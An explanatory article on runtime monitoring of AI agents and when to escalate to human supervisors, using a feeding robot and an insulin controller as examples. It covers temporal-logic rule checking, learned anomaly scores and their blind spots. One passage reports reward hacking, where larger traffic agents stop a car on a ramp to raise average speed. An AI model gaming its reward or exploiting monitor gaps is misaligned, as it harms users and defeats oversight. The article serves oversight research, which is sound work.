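# Runtime monitoring of AI agents and escalation to human supervisors

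## What is being watched, and when is a person called?

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI agent while it works, using a separate component, the monitor, that can raise an alarm and bring in a person. An agent here is any system that chooses and carries out actions, either in software (a program that operates a desktop computer for someone) or through a machine such as a robot arm or a drug pump. The person who answers the alarm is the supervisor, who may be a caregiver, a nurse or a remote operator. Handing a decision to the supervisor is called escalation.

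People used to give computers a command and look at the result, but this is rarely practical with agents that run for hours. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the human role as shifting from commanding to supervising, with attention as the scarce resource because one person may be able to follow one agent closely but not hundreds. A monitor reduces the attention needed by calling a person only when something triggers it, so its builders have to choose how easily it goes off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a trade-off between false alarms, which reduce trust and the agent's autonomy, and missed detections, which let harmful actions go ahead. Either error can injure someone when the agent is feeding a person or setting an insulin dose.

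Those two agents will come up repeatedly. The feeding robot is a real system, described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019). It is a PR2, a large two-armed robot on wheels, programmed to scoop food from a bowl and place it inside the mouth of a person who cannot easily eat unaided. Nine people with motor impairments used it, one of them in his own home. A spoonful takes about 40 seconds, and each spoonful counts here as one run, meaning one execution of a task from start to finish.

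The insulin controller serves people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. *Closed-loop therapy* describes how a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm adjusts the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, and a pump delivers the insulin through a small tube under the skin. The commercial systems still need the user to enter meals, according to *Fully closed-loop systems*. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, and too little for long enough leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

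### The monitoring loop

The process starts with the agent doing its job. For example, a person clicks a button, a camera on the robot's wrist locates the mouth, and the arm moves. In another system, the controller receives a glucose reading and sends a command to the pump.

A monitor runs alongside the agent and reads whatever data it can access. On the feeding robot, it reads six kinds of sensor, including a microphone, a touch-sensitive skin and a gauge for the force on the utensil. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor wrapped around an insulin controller that reads only the incoming sensor readings and the outgoing dose commands. For software agents, the monitor in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reads screenshots, actions, timings and the agent's written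 reasoning. One of the monitors tested in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reads the internal numbers of the neural network that steers a robot arm. This requires access to the network, which an outside buyer may not have.

The monitor uses these readings to compute an anomaly score, a number that rises as the behaviour looks less like some reference. The reference can be a set of written rules, a collection of successful runs, or a trusted policy. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. For an earlier version of the feeding monitor, described in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) trained a network only on normal feeding runs to compress the sensor signals and rebuild them. The less accurately the network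 rebuilt the signals, the higher the score. The monitor raises an alarm once the score passes a set threshold.

Some escalation rules require a person even when nothing looks odd. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule that applies when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend by itself. Under this rule, an agent must ask before permanently deleting a file, even if it has the right file and the deletion is likely to succeed.

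The agent needs a fallback action for the time between the alarm and the person's answer. The feeding robot pauses and returns its arm to the starting pose, keeping the spoon level to avoid spills. Insulin delivery cannot be paused so easily. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, a position paper from the Austrian Diabetes Association, explains that if the glucose signal disappears, open-source controllers return to a stored background dose after a set time, because a continuous supply keeps the risk of ketoacidosis low. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* points out that all existing closed-loop systems fall back on a preset rate when the system fails, so a badly chosen rate puts the patient at risk just when the automation has stopped working. Zhou and colleagues' monitor intervenes more actively by replacing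 an unsafe dose command with a corrective one, but they tested it only in simulation.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation strictly, as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority responds. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the monitor may determine whether a case meets the rule for calling a supervisor, but the supervisor should decide the case itself. The supervisor must therefore have the power to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let the agent resume. Without that power, a supervisor could dismiss an alert but not control what the agent does next.

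In the feeding studies, the user and an experimenter supervised the robot from close by. The user had a stop button that filled the whole screen, and the system treated a click on it like any other anomaly. In the main laboratory study, the robot fed people successfully in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure came from an accidental click. The experimenter had a separate switch that stopped the robot. Because the experimenter was there, Park and colleagues lowered the monitor's sensitivity for the study to avoid false detections. That was sensible in a laboratory but might not be for somebody eating alone.

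### Four things that go by the name of deviation

An alarm signals a deviation, a word that covers at least four overlapping situations. A monitor built to detect one can miss the others, and none of them is the same as harm.

The simplest thing to watch for is a broken written rule. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for writing an organisation's rules in a form that software can check, gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming patients by urgency. One detector fires if the intake takes more than 300 seconds, and another fires if any vital sign is missing. A patient who talks slowly can exceed the time limit without coming to harm. An insulin controller can stay within every limit and still endanger its user, because a dose well below the permitted maximum can be too much for someone whose glucose is already dropping. Zhou and colleagues object to fixed limits in general because a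 check that ignores the patient's current state will produce both false alarms and misses.

A monitor can also compare the agent's behaviour with learned normal behaviour. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) disputes the old belief that an anomaly signals a failure. A robot can often behave anomalously without ever failing, and the resulting alarms overload the operator. Part of the problem is that "anomalous" has several meanings. A value can lie beyond a limit, lie far from all other values, or contradict a trusted model of how the variables are related. For example, a large insulin dose before a large dinner is beyond the limit but normal once the monitor takes the meal into account.

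The reverse case, a bad run that looks normal, is harder to deal with. Park and colleagues' method learns from good runs, so it can't flag a bad run whose signals stay familiar. *RESETTLE* (2026) has a similar gap. Its method steps in when a robot policy's sampled proposals for the next action disagree with one another, but in one of its failure cases the policy puts the butter outside the basket while its proposals agree. In another, a bowl gets caught against a drawer without enough disagreement to trigger help. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Misplaced butter is a minor failure, but an equally consistent error would be worse in a robot that feeds people, where the spoon could hit someone's cheek.

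Judging that a run is heading for task failure means predicting how it will end. Many such failures are trivial. The feeding robot sometimes scooped no fruit, for example, and the person could ask for another try. A run can also succeed at its task and still hurt someone. By the robot's measure, a run is good if the arm delivers yogurt perfectly, even if the person then cannot swallow it. The man who used the robot at home has difficulty swallowing, so the researchers sat him upright and gave him only puréed food.

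Slow drift away from an approved policy shows up over weeks, if at all. Users of the feeding robot can shift the delivery point one centimetre at a time. After a month the spoon may arrive somewhere no tester tried, and this may just be where the user likes it. An insulin controller that adapts to its user might raise its night-time doses so slowly that each night resembles the one before. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent nights will follow the drift and raise no alarm, so it needs a fixed reference, such as recorded behaviour of the approved version.

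An agent's surroundings can also change while the agent itself does not, which is known as distribution shift. Any definition of normal behaviour rests on assumptions about the surroundings, and Gupta and colleagues criticised the robot monitors of their day for not checking those assumptions. Their example is a robot designed for flat floors that ends up on a slope. Illness can similarly change the conditions in which an insulin controller has to work. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a set of British guidelines, recommends switching these controllers to manual mode for inpatients who are unwell, because their insulin needs can change rapidly from day to day. Since the controller's normal behaviour may be wrong for a sick person, the patient and the diabetes team take control in advance, without waiting for an alarm.

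### Watching the agent and watching the person

A home feeding robot needs a monitor for the person as well as the robot, because the person may be unable to swallow while the arm is working normally. Park and colleagues suggest that feeding robots may in future need an emergency alarm that alerts nearby caregivers, for users who cannot clear their own airway.

Hospitals have monitored patients for decades with alarms on heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and most of what is known about working with frequent alarms comes from there. Monitoring of AI agents has a much shorter history. Some of the lessons from hospitals apply to it, including that false alarms wear down the people who respond to them, whatever machine produces them.

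The insulin controller shows how the two jobs differ. A low-glucose alarm monitors the patient and goes off whatever the cause, whether a faulty command, a skipped meal or a long walk. A monitor on the controller checks the dose commands. Zhou and colleagues note that an erroneous command takes some time to produce a dangerous state in the body, so a monitor can stop the command before the pump carries it out. This allows earlier action than the glucose alarm does. But the monitor relies on accurate glucose readings, and it can do nothing about harm that starts outside the controller.

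An agent's normal behaviour might also change overnight when a manufacturer ships new software, whereas the safe range for blood oxygen does not. An agent can stop halfway through a task and wait for instructions, which a patient cannot. Responding to the alarms takes different skills, because a low oxygen reading calls for treatment, while an alarm about the agent requires someone to judge whether to trust the machine. The British guidelines warn that staff outside diabetes care will not know these systems.

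### Four outcomes and how to count them

A run has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it contained a deviation and whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 spoonfuls from a feeding robot.

| | Run with a deviation (50) | Sound run (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm in time** | Correct alarm: 40 | False alarm: 57 |
| **No alarm, or too late** | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 893 |

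Recall is the share of deviations that the monitor catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that set off an alarm, 57 of 950, or 6%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 of 97, or about 41%. Most alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 6%, because sound runs far outnumber deviations. At 75 spoonfuls a day, the caregiver would get about four false alarms.

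Lead time is the time, or the number of steps, between the alarm and the harm or the end of the run. Suppose the 40 correct alarms come a median of two seconds before the spoon would hit the face. That may be enough time for the arm to stop, but it is too short for a caregiver in the next room to intervene, so preventing the harm depends on the fallback action. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stress that an accurate alarm can arrive too late for recovery. If four of the 40 alarms came only after contact, they would count as misses and recall would fall to 72%.

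All these figures depend on what counts as a sound run, and so on which of the four kinds of deviation are considered. Both Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues measure false alarms on runs that completed their task. If an agent finished its job but opened a file that the rules put off limits, its run would count as sound and an alarm about the file would count as false. *Policy Cards* uses a different measure for its patient-sorting agent, the share of escalations that clinicians later judge to have been warranted, and sets a target of 90%. This is a proposed goal with no measured result behind it, and the invented feeding monitor would fall far short of it.

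## How does a monitor check an agent against written rules?

A monitor can check a written rule only if a program can work out, at every moment of the run, whether the behaviour complies. A program can check "Keep the force on the spoon at or below 5 newtons whenever the spoon is within 10 centimetres of the face" if the robot senses both the force and the distance, but "Be gentle near the face" doesn't specify anything to measure. Runtime verification is the field that turns precise requirements like the first rule into working monitors.

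*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes how to turn a requirement into a monitor. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton reads the run's events one by one and may change state with each. It stores only its current state, so it stays small however long the run lasts. For almost all the formulas in a collection of real-world specifications, the paper's monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

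Runtime verification checks only the run in progress, so it works on an agent whose internals are hidden from the buyer, but it gives no assurance about future runs. Model checking, an older technique, examines every possible execution in advance, which requires a complete description of the system.

### Four operators

Temporal logic starts from propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the spoon is level". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, adds operators that connect one moment to later ones.

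| Operator | Symbol | When it is true | Example for the feeding robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | ○p | p is true at the next step | ○stopped: the arm is at rest one step from now |
| Until | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬approach U click: the arm stays away from the face until the user clicks |
| Eventually | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step | ◇home: the arm gets back to its starting pose |
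| Always | □p | p is true now and at every later step | □level: the spoon never tips |

The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if ... then". ◇p ("eventually p") is short for "true U p", since "true" holds at every step and so puts no condition on the steps before p holds. □p ("always p") is short for ¬◇¬p, which means that p never fails.

### Three verdicts

Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but a monitor has only the run so far. Bauer and colleagues deal with this by considering every way the run could continue. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation would satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

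The "until" rule in the table can produce all three verdicts. Before anything happens, it is undecided. If the arm approaches before the click, the rule is permanently violated. If the click comes first, the rule is satisfied for the rest of that spoonful and the monitor can stop checking it. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because its user could not tell a fulfilled rule from one the agent may still break.

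While a run is in progress, a monitor can detect that an "always" rule has been broken, but it cannot confirm that the rule will hold to the end. Suppose the spoon has stayed level for 39 seconds of a 40-second spoonful. It could still tip in the last second, so the verdict is undecided. A single tilted reading would settle the verdict, because nothing later in the run could undo the violation. If the spoon stays level to the end, the log will show that the rule was kept, but until then the monitor can report only that it has not been broken yet.

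"Eventually" rules work the other way round. The rule ◇home is satisfied as soon as the arm gets home, but it can never be violated by waiting, because the arm might still return at the next step. An arm that has been frozen against someone's cheek for an hour has not broken a rule that it must eventually retreat. Similarly, in an example from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice complies whether it pays today or months from now. For some rules, a monitor can never reach a verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at a destination and leave it infinitely often, which no finite flight can prove or disprove.

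A deadline solves the problem, because once half a second has passed without a retreat, the rule "the arm retreats within half a second" can no longer be satisfied. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to a timed logic for rules of this kind. A rule can also cover the time before an event, so that the monitor can give its verdict as soon as the event happens. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a rule that flags a launch for an urgent casualty if there is no casualty record from the preceding hour. The researchers also ran their rules through a separate monitoring program, because a monitor is software and can have bugs.

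### One rule, step by step

Consider a rule for the feeding robot, with invented numbers. Whenever the spoon is near the face, the force on it must stay at or below 5 newtons (N), roughly the weight of half a litre of water. If the force passes that limit, the arm must be retreating within half a second. In symbols, this gives two formulas:

- Force rule: □(near → force ≤ 5 N)
- Retreat rule: □((near ∧ force > 5 N) → ◇ within 0.5 s retreating)

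It is better to keep the rules separate. If the engineer joined them with "and", the combined rule would be violated as soon as the force went over the limit, and the monitor would reach its final verdict before anyone knew whether the arm had pulled back.

In the trace below, the sensors report every quarter of a second. A real force gauge would be much faster.

| Time (s) | Near face | Force (N) | Retreating | Force rule | Retreat rule |
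|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | no | 0.1 | no | undecided | undecided |
| 0.25 | yes | 2.1 | no | undecided | undecided |
| 0.50 | yes | 3.8 | no | undecided | undecided |
| 0.75 | yes | 5.6 | no | violated | undecided, deadline at 1.25 s |
| 1.00 | yes | 4.7 | no | violated | undecided, deadline at 1.25 s |
| 1.25 | yes | 3.0 | yes | violated | undecided, deadline met |

The automaton for the retreat rule needs three states: no deadline running, deadline running, and violated. It starts in the first. The reading of 5.6 N at 0.75 seconds moves it to the second and starts a clock. The force drops at 1.00 seconds, but the deadline keeps running because the rule requires the arm to retreat, and it hasn't yet. At 1.25 seconds the arm is retreating, just in time, and the automaton returns to its first state. The verdict remains undecided because the spoon could press too hard again later.

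If the arm had still been in place at 1.25 seconds, it would also have violated the retreat rule. That failure is more serious because it means the fallback action didn't work, and it may call for a stronger response.

The force rule, by contrast, stays violated for the rest of the run, so a second hard push would not change its verdict. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by resetting a rule after each verdict. Their monitor can then count repeated violations, and one mistaken reading does not make a verdict permanent.

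### How close the agent came to the limit

The verdict on the force rule stays the same for the first three readings, although the spoon goes from touching nothing to pressing at three-quarters of the limit. Signal temporal logic, which grew out of Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic's 2004 work on monitoring continuous signals, can measure this change. It applies the same operators to measured quantities and gives each rule a robustness value, which is the margin by which the rule holds. With a limit of 5 N and a measured force of 3.8 N, the margin is 1.2 N. A negative margin means the agent has broken the rule.

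The margin of a longer formula is calculated from the margins of its parts. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole period, because the rule must hold at every moment. "Eventually" takes the largest. For the readings taken near the face, the margin of the force rule is therefore the smallest value of 5 − force so far. In the trace, it falls from 2.9 N to 1.2 N and then to −0.6 N.

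The margin gives an early warning. It shrank by 1.7 N between 0.25 and 0.50 seconds, and at that pace it would reach zero in less than 0.2 seconds. A monitor set to raise an alarm whenever the margin fell below 1.5 N would have done so at 0.50 seconds, a quarter of a second before the violation. But it would also raise a false alarm for every spoonful that peaked at 3.8 N. The margin with its sign reversed is an anomaly score like any other, and someone has to choose its threshold.

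Margins in different units are awkward to combine. The force rule is equivalent to "the spoon is not near the face, or the force is low". A spoon 12 centimetres from the face is 2 centimetres outside the zone, and the force may be 1.2 N below its limit. Taking the larger margin makes no sense until an engineer decides how many newtons count as one centimetre, and that decision affects how early the warning comes.

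### When the events are written in words

Software agents rarely produce readings as clear as a force in newtons. For example, to check a rule that a shop's agent must not ship a product until the customer's payment is confirmed, the monitor has to determine from a string of messages whether payment has been confirmed. Alamdari and colleagues use a labeller for this, a component that reads the inputs and outputs so far and lists which propositions are true. They used large language models (LLMs), the text-generating networks behind chatbots, as labellers and used the logic for the reasoning about time.

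Their monitor rewrites the formula after each step instead of building an automaton, as Bauer and colleagues do. □p becomes "p is true now, and □p holds for the rest of the run". ◇p becomes "p is true now, or ◇p holds later". If the rule is that the agent must pick something up and later put it down, then after the pick-up only "eventually put it down" is left. When the remaining formula reduces to "false", the agent has broken the rule. An engineer can read the remaining formula, and can add a rule without rebuilding anything. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) used a computer proof assistant to prove that this rewriting technique is sound.

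Alamdari and colleagues compared checking rules with the logic to a simpler approach, which is to show an LLM the log and the rules and ask it what went wrong. They used logs from agents in three text-based environments: a truck-delivery puzzle, a cooking game and a simulated science lab. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the logic, were better at finding violations than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of order and timing.

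A second experiment used made-up sequences about coloured shapes and animals, so that recognising the events was trivial. The models had to judge whether one event occurred and another followed it, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. The smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 steps and fell close to chance. The strongest models handled this simple pattern well but did worse on a more complex one. The models tested include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the performance gap may now be smaller. In the comparison on agent logs, the correct answers came from applying the same logic to perfect labels, so the test could reveal labelling mistakes but not a badly written rule.

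Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always right if the labels are perfect. Their LLM labellers were 98–99% accurate in the science lab and 87–99% accurate in the cooking game, but only 77–79% accurate in the truck puzzle. Even a labeller that is right 98% of the time at each step, with independent errors, has only about a 45% chance of getting through 40 steps without a mistake. Many of those mistakes will not affect a verdict, but some will cause false alarms or missed violations.

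The paper also describes a monitor that acts on predicted violations. At each step it samples several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour, in the experiments up to three steps ahead, and works out what share of them would break a rule. If four continuations out of ten do, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
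- It adds the part of the rule that is still unfulfilled to the agent's instructions.
- It hands the step to a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules and none about the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced the violation rate without making the agent significantly worse at its tasks. The improvement varied in size, and no single method is a safe default. The researchers also chose agents weak enough to break rules fairly often, so a stronger agent would have less to gain. None of the interventions calls a person, although the same risk estimate could trigger an escalation. The method would be harder to use on a feeding robot, because sampling ten possible arm movements will not predict when the person is going to sneeze.

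### A test on a simulated robot

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested written rules on a simulated robot arm mounted on a mobile base. Every request from the agent had to pass a set of rules before the robot moved, and a separate "watcher" then monitored the movement. The rules varied between four settings, all of them simulated: a relaxed simulation, a restricted real robot, a space shared with people, and a test mode. The agent attempted something unauthorised in half of the 1,000 trials, and in the rest the researchers introduced a problem partway through, such as too much force or a person coming too close.

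The checks before movement blocked 96.2% of the unauthorised actions. Two rival designs that also checked requests in advance did equally well, but they detected none of the problems that arose later, because they had nothing watching by then. Safety checks built into the robot's individual skills caught 35.1% of those later problems, and the watcher caught 61.3%. Its results varied by type:

| Violation during the run | Share detected |
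|---|---|
| Action did not achieve its required result | 75.8% |
| Speed too high | 73.5% |
| Too many retries | 69.7% |
| Force too high | 68.8% |
| Robot in a forbidden zone | 50.3% |
| Person too close | 24.8% |

The 61.3% mostly reflects the researchers' own settings. They set the watcher's sensitivity to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the simulation used that number as the probability of detecting a violation. These values average 0.60. Qin and colleagues attribute the extra 1.3 percentage points to violations that lasted long enough for the watcher to get a second chance to detect them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a force rule would catch excessive force on a real arm with real sensors.

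The 24.8% for human proximity has a different cause. The proximity check was active only at sensitivities above 0.7, and only the space shared with people was set that high. In the other three settings, the watcher ignored anyone who came close, by design. If the shared space accounts for a quarter of the trials and the watcher catches 90% of cases there, the overall rate should be about 22.5%, which is close to the reported result. So the check probably worked where it was active. Qin and colleagues describe this as a calibration problem, but it would be dangerous in a building, because people walk into areas marked as empty.

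The researchers kept the sensitivity low in the permissive settings to avoid false alarms. When they raised it to the maximum everywhere, detection rose to 96.4% and no unsafe action continued. But they report no false-alarm rate for the watcher, so readers can't tell how many safe runs it would have interrupted.

### What rules leave out

A rule covers only what its author foresaw. The force rule does not cover yogurt that is too hot, or a person who has started to cough with the spoon still in their mouth. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to list all the propositions that matter and to turn a vague description of good behaviour into a formula. They also point out that choosing what to encode means choosing whose interests come first. A caregiver who wants the meal over in twenty minutes and a user who wants to eat slowly might write different rules about speed.

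Rules also depend on sensors to report the facts they name. Suppose the camera loses sight of the face, so the software sets "near" to false. The force rule begins with "if the spoon is near the face", so it is now satisfied however hard the spoon presses, and the monitor raises no alarm. A careful engineer would add a rule that the camera must have located the face within the last fraction of a second whenever the arm is extended, but only after thinking of this failure. Rule-based monitors for insulin controllers depend on the glucose sensor in the same way.

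The system that Qin and colleagues tested makes separate requests, such as to grasp a particular object, which a program can compare with a list of permissions. Many newer robots make no such requests because their policy converts camera images directly into continuous movement, which leaves little for a monitor to check against a rule. Qin and colleagues suggest that rules for these robots would have to apply to the movement itself, for example by limiting how fast or where the robot may move.

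The main argument for rules is that people can inspect them. A safety officer can read the whole list before the robot enters someone's home, and can lower the force limit from 5 N to 4 N for one user without retraining anything. When an alarm goes off, the supervisor can see which rule the agent broke, and the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built also supplies the steps that led to the verdict. The checks are also fast. Each one took about a quarter of a microsecond in the robot simulation. Messages between parts of a real robot would add perhaps 100 to 500 microseconds, but an arm typically updates its movements only every 1 to 10 milliseconds.

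Rules also need no training data, so a force rule can protect the user as soon as the robot starts feeding them. Qin and colleagues propose deriving some rules from existing safety standards for robots, so that developers don't have to write them all from scratch. Someone still has to set the force limit, here 5 N, and choosing it for a particular person's mouth probably requires measuring forces during a few meals.

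## How does a monitor learn what normal behaviour looks like?

A learned monitor works from recordings of an agent instead of written rules. It needs data before it can start, but it can react to events that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a spoon catching on a user's collar. The events it reacts to depend on what it compares the agent with. Researchers have tried comparing the agent with a second, trusted policy, a collection of successful runs, the agent's own alternative plans, and labelled examples of success and failure.

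The choice matters most when something is new but harmless. Suppose the user of the feeding robot wears a red scarf that appears in none of the recordings, and the robot feeds them without trouble. Such changes are common in homes, so a monitor that raises an alarm at each one would soon be a nuisance.

Researchers usually compare these monitors by AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. For example, 3 failed runs and 4 sound runs form 12 pairs. If the failed run has the higher score in 9 of them, the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes monitors easy to compare but means that a caregiver can't use it to work out how many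 false alarms to expect.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies agents that do well on the measure used to train them but badly at what their designers wanted. In one of its traffic simulations, a car had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the training rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The change was sudden, so results from the smaller networks gave little warning of it.

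The researchers built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether a monitor could detect such policies. The monitor has access to a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though it is not the best possible. Each policy gives a probability for every available action. The monitor runs the unknown policy and, every few steps, measures how far its probabilities are from those the trusted policy would give in the same situation.

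Suppose the feeding robot's spoon is close to the user's mouth, the mouth is closed, and the robot can either wait or move forward. The trusted policy waits with probability 0.9 and moves with probability 0.1. A software update has reversed these numbers. Pan and colleagues used two measures of the difference, both of which run from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common:

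- The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, which here is 0.5 for each action. For either policy the result is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. The divergence is the mean of the two results, so it is also 0.53.
- The Hellinger distance, as the paper defines it, takes the square root of every probability, squares the difference between the policies for each action, adds these up and halves the total. That gives ½ × [(√0.9 − √0.1)² + (√0.1 − √0.9)²] = 0.40.

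If the update had only lowered the probability of waiting from 0.9 to 0.8, the two values would be about 0.014 and 0.010.

The monitor then has to turn many such comparisons into one score. A spoonful might produce 40 comparisons, 39 with a Hellinger distance of 0.01 and one, at the closed mouth, with 0.40. The mean is only 0.02, which looks harmless, but the range (the largest value minus the smallest) is 0.39. The mean is better for detecting a policy that is slightly different all the time, and the range for one that is very different for a moment.

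None of the three monitors worked reliably. On the task with the car stopped on the ramp, the two monitors that used a mean had AUROCs of 53% and 55%, hardly better than guessing, and the one that used the range had 71%. On a simulated response to COVID, where the agent set the level of social distancing, the mean Jensen-Shannon score had an AUROC of 45% and the range score had 88%. On another merging task, the range score had 57% and both means had 75%. Each monitor fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and an operator would not know in advance which one to pick. The samples were also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task. One task had 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, so its best AUROC of 81% means that the monitor correctly ranked 17 of the 21 possible pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy.

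The same paper also describes training simulated insulin controllers, but its detection tasks covered only traffic and COVID, so it offers no evidence on whether the method would catch a bad dosing policy.

Polynomaly scores a whole policy after several runs, so it is closer to a check on a software update than to an alarm that sounds while the agent is working. A monitor could make the same comparison at each step, as long as the trusted policy can run alongside the agent. The score would still measure difference rather than harm, so an update that improved on the trusted policy would score high, and a mistake that both policies make would score zero.

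### Distance from successful runs

Without a trusted policy, a monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with recordings of successful runs. Raw camera images are hard to compare, so many monitors use features, the numbers that the agent's network computes from its inputs when choosing an action. The monitor then measures how far the current features are from the recorded ones.

Plain distance is misleading because some features vary much more than others. Suppose two unrelated features both average 10 in good runs, but the first has a standard deviation (a typical spread) of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 5. A state with values 13 and 10 is 3 units from the average, and a state with values 10 and 15 is 5 units away. Mahalanobis distance measures in standard deviations instead. The 13 is three standard deviations from its average and the 15 is only one, so the squared distances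 are 9 and 1, and the first state correctly counts as more unusual. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for features that tend to change together, so two values that are each ordinary but never occur together can still count as far from normal.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied this to the features of game-playing agents in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They grouped the recorded states by the action the agent chose, calculated the average and spread of each group, and scored each new state by its squared distance to the nearest group. If the features in a group follow a bell curve, standard statistical tables show how rare any distance is. With two features, about 5% of normal states score above 5.99, so a monitor with that threshold would raise an alarm for a state that scored 9.

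Recordings of normal behaviour may contain some bad states, which widen the estimated spread and make later anomalies look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a robust version that estimates the average and spread from the most tightly clustered part of the data. They tested both versions on Atari games, using random noise, deliberately altered images and pictures from other games as anomalies. The robust version did as well as the plain one or significantly better, although a picture from a different game is a much cruder anomaly than a spoon two centimetres off course.

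The feeding robot's 2017 monitor measures familiarity by how well a network can rebuild the sensor signals. The network is a variational autoencoder with a long short-term memory (LSTM), which lets it use what happened earlier in the spoonful. Twenty times a second, it takes in 17 signals: the sound level, the forces on the spoon, the torques in the arm's joints, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth. It compresses them to three numbers, from which it produces an expected value and a margin of uncertainty for each signal. The anomaly score is high when the real readings are unlikely given those values and margins, so an error of a given size raises the score more in a steady signal than in a variable one.

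Even when a feeding goes normally, the network reconstructs some moments less accurately than others. If scores always rise when the spoon touches the lips, a fixed threshold high enough to allow for that will be too high for the rest of the movement. Park and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the three compressed numbers, the score a normal run would have at each point. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds this prediction by a set margin. At the same false-alarm rate, this method caught more anomalies than a fixed threshold did.

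The data came from 1,555 runs with 24 able-bodied people, including 1,203 normal runs used only for initial training. The test used the other 352 runs, from eight people, and 160 of these contained one of 12 kinds of anomaly. The anomalies included a user hitting the spoon, a blocked view of the face, a noise in the room and a frozen robot. The researchers trained the monitor on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each person had been the test case. The monitor's AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.808 for the next best method given the same signals.

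That is a good result for people the monitor had not seen, but the anomalies were staged, and participants had watched videos that showed them what to do. Some of the anomalies, such as a noise in the room, need not be dangerous, so the test counts as correct some alarms that a caregiver at home would call false.

### Disagreement among the robot's own plans

A monitor that reacts only to unfamiliar surroundings will interrupt a robot that is coping well with them. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans disagree with one another.

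To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses two small networks that receive the same features. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The score is the gap between their outputs, which is small for familiar observations and usually larger for unfamiliar ones because the copying network never trained on anything similar.

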